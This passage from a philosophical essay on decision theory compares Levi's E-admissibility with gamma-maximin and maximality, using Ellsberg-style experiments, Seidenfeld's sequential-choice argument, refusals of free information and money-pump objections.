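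Arló-Costa and Helzner (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion*, later proposed a single explanation of Ellsberg's two-urn and three-colour problems in terms of imprecise probabilities, and reported an experiment that supported it. Other researchers have found choices that such an explanation does not account for. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in the usual Ellsberg experiment someone else knows the urn's composition, and that it is sensible to avoid betting against someone better informed. When Chen removed this difference in information but left the probabilities unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. Levi's theory permits that preference, but an agent who always chose the option with the highest minimum expected utility would not have it.

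Jabarian (2022) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations more sharply. A bet wins if two balls drawn from an urn have the same colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. An urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls gives a 50 per cent chance of winning. Any other mixture gives a better chance, such as 52 per cent with 60 red balls and 40 blue. An urn of unknown composition is therefore at least as good as the even urn, whatever it contains. But 45 per cent of subjects preferred the even urn, and subjects were willing to pay 8.5 per cent more for it.

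Indeterminacy gives Levi's agent no reason to pay that premium. If she has not ruled out that the unknown urn is also evenly mixed, the two bets could tie in expected utility, and she may take either. The even urn is no more secure, since both bets have the same worst payoff and the same lowest expected utility. The subjects who paid more for the even urn either disliked unknown chances as such or did not see that the unknown urn's odds were at least as good.

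## Is it better to give up ordering than independence?

Experiments can't settle whether a standard of rational choice should give up independence, as Allais and Ellsberg proposed, or ordering, as Levi did. The dispute has therefore focused on simple invented problems in which the two kinds of theory prescribe different choices.

### Three rules for three options

One such problem comes from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi. An agent has ruled out all probabilities for an event E except those from 0.25 to 0.75. She can choose one of three options, with payoffs in units of utility.

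- A pays 1 if E occurs and nothing if it does not.
- B pays 1 if E does not occur and nothing if it does.
- C pays 0.4 either way.

If *p* is the probability of E, A has expected utility *p* and B has 1 − *p*. Each can be as low as 0.25 or as high as 0.75.

Gamma-maximin scores options by their lowest expected utility, so it selects C. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a similar rule in 1982. Like Ellsberg's rule, gamma-maximin preserves ordering but violates independence. A and B both score 0.25, so the agent is indifferent between them. If a fair coin decides which one she gets, she has an even chance of winning 1 whether or not E occurs, so this lottery scores 0.5. Under independence, a coin toss between two equally good options can't be better than either.

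E-admissibility excludes only C, because either A or B has an expected utility of at least 0.5 whatever *p* is. Maximality, which the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley favoured, excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected utility on every permissible function. It therefore also allows C, because A is worse than C if *p* is below 0.4 and B is worse than C if *p* is above 0.6.

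Now suppose C pays 0.6. It is then the best option if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it becomes E-admissible.

| Rule | Allowed if C pays 0.4 | Allowed if C pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | C | C |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A, B or C |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or C |

Levi considered maximality's insensitivity to this change a serious defect. The rule compares options only in pairs, and in both versions neither option in any pair is better under every permissible probability. It therefore allows the same choices in both versions, even though C is best under some permissible probability in one and under none in the other.

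Levi supported his stricter rule with an analogy to belief. A person should not judge a proposition true if she has ruled it out as impossible. Likewise, she should not choose an option if she has ruled out every probability on which it would be best.

A mathematical result also counts against C. David Pearce proved in 1984 that if an option from a finite list is not best under any probability, some lottery over the available options has a higher expected payoff in every state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use this theorem in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. Here the lottery can be the fair coin toss between A and B, which is worth 0.5 whether or not E occurs, while C pays 0.4.

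But the agent may not be able to toss a coin. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that people can always mix their options, in which case maximality would also exclude C. Levi replied that problems where people can do this are the exception, and that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. I think he was right, but this weakens the argument from the lottery, because an agent who can't toss the coin gains nothing if tossing it would be better than taking C.

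The case against C then rests on Levi's principle that security should count only after expected utility has narrowed the options. Someone drawn to C's guaranteed 0.4 rejects that principle.

### How the menu changes the choice

A drawback of Levi's rule is that adding an option can reverse the agent's choice between two others if she uses lowest expected utility to choose among the E-admissible options. When she is offered only A and C, both are E-admissible, since C has the higher expected utility only if *p* is below 0.4. She takes C because its lowest expected utility is 0.4 and A's is 0.25. She also takes C when offered only B and C. When all three are available, she cannot choose C but may choose A, even though she would choose C over A if B were withdrawn.

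Gamma-maximin never produces such shifts, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin counted this as an advantage. Levi answered that we should expect choices to be consistent across menus only if those choices reveal a ranking, which his agent does not have.

C also drops out for a reason. When the agent has only A and C, low values of *p* favour C. Once B is available, those values favour B instead, and no value favours C. The security step, rather than this change, explains why A becomes acceptable while C is still on offer. An agent who omits that step may take A from either menu.

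None of the three rules exposes an agent to a sure loss from bets considered together. Schervish and colleagues prove that if a rule requires an agent to accept each of several bets when the alternative is not betting, the bets cannot add up to a loss in every state. A difference of this kind between the rules can appear only when choices are made in stages.

### Seidenfeld's argument

Walley worried about an agent who makes two cautious choices in a row. Suppose she is offered A or C, and later B or C. If she takes C both times, she gets 0.8, whereas A and B together would have paid exactly 1. Levi replied that if she expects both offers, she should treat them as one decision and take A and B. If she is unsure whether the second offer will come, she can include that uncertainty in her calculations. This reply is good when she can settle both choices in advance, but it doesn't cover an agent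 who must leave the second choice to her later self.

In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld considered agents who foresee their later choices and adopt only plans that they would carry out. He argued that such an agent becomes incoherent if she keeps ordering and drops independence, but not if she follows Levi's theory. His argument relies on a substitution principle, which says that an acceptable plan should stay acceptable when an option at a later choice point is replaced by another that the agent considers equally good.

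Gamma-maximin violates this principle in the example. Suppose a plan starts with a fair coin toss and then, however the coin lands, offers the agent a choice between a certain 0.25 and a certain 0.2. She would take the 0.25, so the plan is worth 0.25 to her and she prefers C to it. Now suppose A replaces the 0.25 after heads and B replaces it after tails. Once the coin has landed, she considers either one exactly as good as 0.25. But the plan as a whole now gives her an even chance of winning 1, so it scores 0.5 and she prefers it to C.

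Levi's agent is not indifferent between A and a guaranteed 0.25, because A has a higher expected utility on every permissible function except the one that sets *p* at 0.25. When she is indifferent between two options, swapping one for the other leaves the plan's expected utility unchanged on every permissible function, so it can't affect which plans are E-admissible.

This protection covers only the first step of Levi's theory. A certain 0.5 and a fair coin toss for 1 or nothing have the same expected utility, but the coin toss has a lower worst payoff. An agent who compares worst payoffs, as Levi's solution to Allais's problem requires, could choose a different plan if one replaced the other. Levi could answer that the two are not equally good by all of her criteria, but a critic of independence could then claim the same freedom to decide what counts as equally good.

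### The replies to Seidenfeld

The journal that published Seidenfeld's paper printed comments from two opponents. As the *Editors' Note* explains, Edward McClennen would give up independence, while the economist Peter Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory.

McClennen (1988) replied in *Ordering and Independence* as a defender of what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out the plan she adopted even if, without a plan, she would choose differently at the later stage. McClennen also questioned the substitution principle. Rabinowicz (1995) cites him for the point that the principle may be so close to independence that it is just as disputable. The example supports this, because replacing the certain payoffs with A and B improves the plan only in that A pays when B does not, and someone who rejects independence thinks such combinations matter.

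Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, defended ordering. His wider argument for expected utility theory starts from the idea that an agent's behaviour should depend only on the consequences open to her, not on how a decision is divided into stages. Levi's theory fails this test if the agent uses lowest expected utility as her tie-breaker. Suppose she must first either take A or move on to a choice between B and C. She knows that she will take C if she moves on, so she is in effect choosing between A and C, and she takes C. Levi would have forbidden her to choose C if she had faced all three options at once.

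Seidenfeld responded to his critics with a separate proof of the substitution principle. Rabinowicz argued that the proof was invalid, and Seidenfeld replied that it was meant only for agents whose preferences are stable throughout the decision. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), Rabinowicz tried to answer this reply by clarifying what stability involves.

Katie Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, found Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than earlier critics had, because she located its crux elsewhere, in how an agent should predict her own future choices between options to which she is indifferent. Suppose the gamma-maximin agent will choose between A and 0.25 after heads, and between B and 0.25 after tails. If she expects to pick A and B, the plan scores 0.5 and is better than C. If she expects to pick 0.25 both times,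 it scores 0.25 and is worse. Her present decision therefore depends on how she expects to break two ties, even though she will be indifferent between the options when she makes each choice.

An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because the plan is worth the same to her however she breaks a tie. Levi's agent doesn't have it with options she considers equally good, but she does have to predict her choices between options she can't compare. Her position is more comfortable than the gamma-maximin agent's in one respect, because she never regarded those choices as unimportant.

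Steele considered how one might resist Seidenfeld's conclusions. She also criticised Hammond's argument and built a related one, modelled on arguments that an agent will accept a series of bets that must lose money. Seidenfeld's argument does not depend on a sure loss, so it remains relevant for philosophers who deny that such losses show irrationality.

### Refusing free information

Staged choices can also make information unwelcome. Seidenfeld (2007), in *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, describes a bet that turns into A if a fair coin lands heads and into B if it lands tails. Before the toss, this bet has an expected utility of 0.5 on every permissible function, so the agent prefers it to C. If she sees the coin land heads before choosing, the bet is A, whose lowest expected utility is 0.25, so under gamma-maximin she takes C. If she sees tails, the bet is B and she again takes C. She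 would give up anything less than 0.10 to avoid seeing the result of a toss that tells her nothing about E.

In a variation that shows how much she can forgo, she holds a sure 0.35 and may either add 0.10 to it or watch the toss for free. If she watches, she may exchange her 0.35 for A after heads or for B after tails. Under gamma-maximin she would refuse both exchanges, because the minimum expected value of each is 0.25, which is less than 0.35. Watching is therefore worth nothing to her, so she takes the 0.10 and ends up with 0.45.

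If she watched and always made the exchange, her expected utility would be 0.5 on every permissible function, a gain of 0.15. On some functions she could do better. If *p* is 0.25, for example, she should keep her 0.35 after heads and exchange it only after tails, for an expected utility of 0.55. The free look is thus worth between 0.15 and 0.20 on any one permissible function, and she has turned it down for 0.10.

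E-admissibility allows an agent to make both exchanges and collect the larger gain. But if she breaks ties by lowest expected utility, she too will keep her 0.35 after either result. If she foresees this, she will take the 0.10, just as the gamma-maximin agent does. Giving up ordering therefore avoids the loss only if she also drops this tie-breaker or can commit herself to the exchanges in advance. A resolute gamma-maximin agent can also avoid the loss by committing herself, so this case separates the two approaches less than it first appears to.

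### Can someone exploit an agent who has no ranking?

A more recent argument for independence applies directly to the Allais and Ellsberg choices. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, considers someone who strictly prefers bet I to bet II in Ellsberg's problem, and bet IV to bet III. Because these preferences are strict, they should survive a small enough charge, say $1, on the preferred bets. A fair coin decides which pair she faces. After heads she pays $1 to have bet I instead of bet II, and after tails she pays $1 for bet IV instead of bet III.

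Before the toss, her plan gives her an even chance of winning $100 but costs her a dollar. Choosing bets II and III would have given her the same chance for free, whatever the mixture in the urn. The same construction works for Allais's options, because a coin toss between options 1 and 4 gives each prize the same probability as a coin toss between options 2 and 3.

Besides the assumption about small charges, Gustafsson needs three others. First, a rational agent prefers a plan that replaces every possible result with a better one of the same probability. Second, she does not follow a plan if she prefers another she could follow. Third, rational preferences never force her to break a requirement of rationality. McClennen's resolute agent would dispute how the second assumption applies after the toss, when keeping to the cheaper plan means taking a bet she now likes less.

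Levi's agent does not strictly prefer bet I to bet II, so the argument doesn't show that her preferences are irrational. But she may still behave just as badly. If she breaks ties by comparing the options' lowest expected utilities, she will pay the dollar after either result, even though before the toss she would have preferred the plan that costs nothing. The tie-breaker is at fault, because her preferences also allow her to take the free bet after either result.

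An agent who has no ranking can also be exploited by a money pump, a sequence of permissible trades that is certain to leave her worse off. Suppose she holds a guaranteed 0.41. E-admissibility allows her to exchange it for A, and then to exchange A for C, which pays 0.40, so she loses 0.01. Security protects her here, since an agent who compares lowest expected utilities would not give up the 0.41 for A. Even without security, she does not have to make the trades, and if she foresees both offers she can follow Levi's advice and treat them as one decision.

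Money pumps are a weaker objection to incomplete preferences than to preferences that require the agent to make every trade in the sequence. Gustafsson, who defends independence, says that it seems impossible to establish completeness with such arguments. This is awkward for the full defence of expected utility theory, because his arguments for the stronger versions of independence take completeness as a premise.

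In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Levi argued that the threat of becoming a money pump does not prove that an agent's preferences must be free of cycles, or that she must revise her probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule. Rabinowicz wrote in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* that Levi accepted arguments from the bad results of choices made at a single time but thought that arguments from choices spread over time had no validity at all, a view Rabinowicz did not share.

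If Levi was right, he could dismiss the money pump against his own agent, but he could not use similar losses, including the refusal of free information, as objections to gamma-maximin. His case for giving up ordering would then depend mainly on the principle that an agent should choose only options that are best under at least one probability she still allows.
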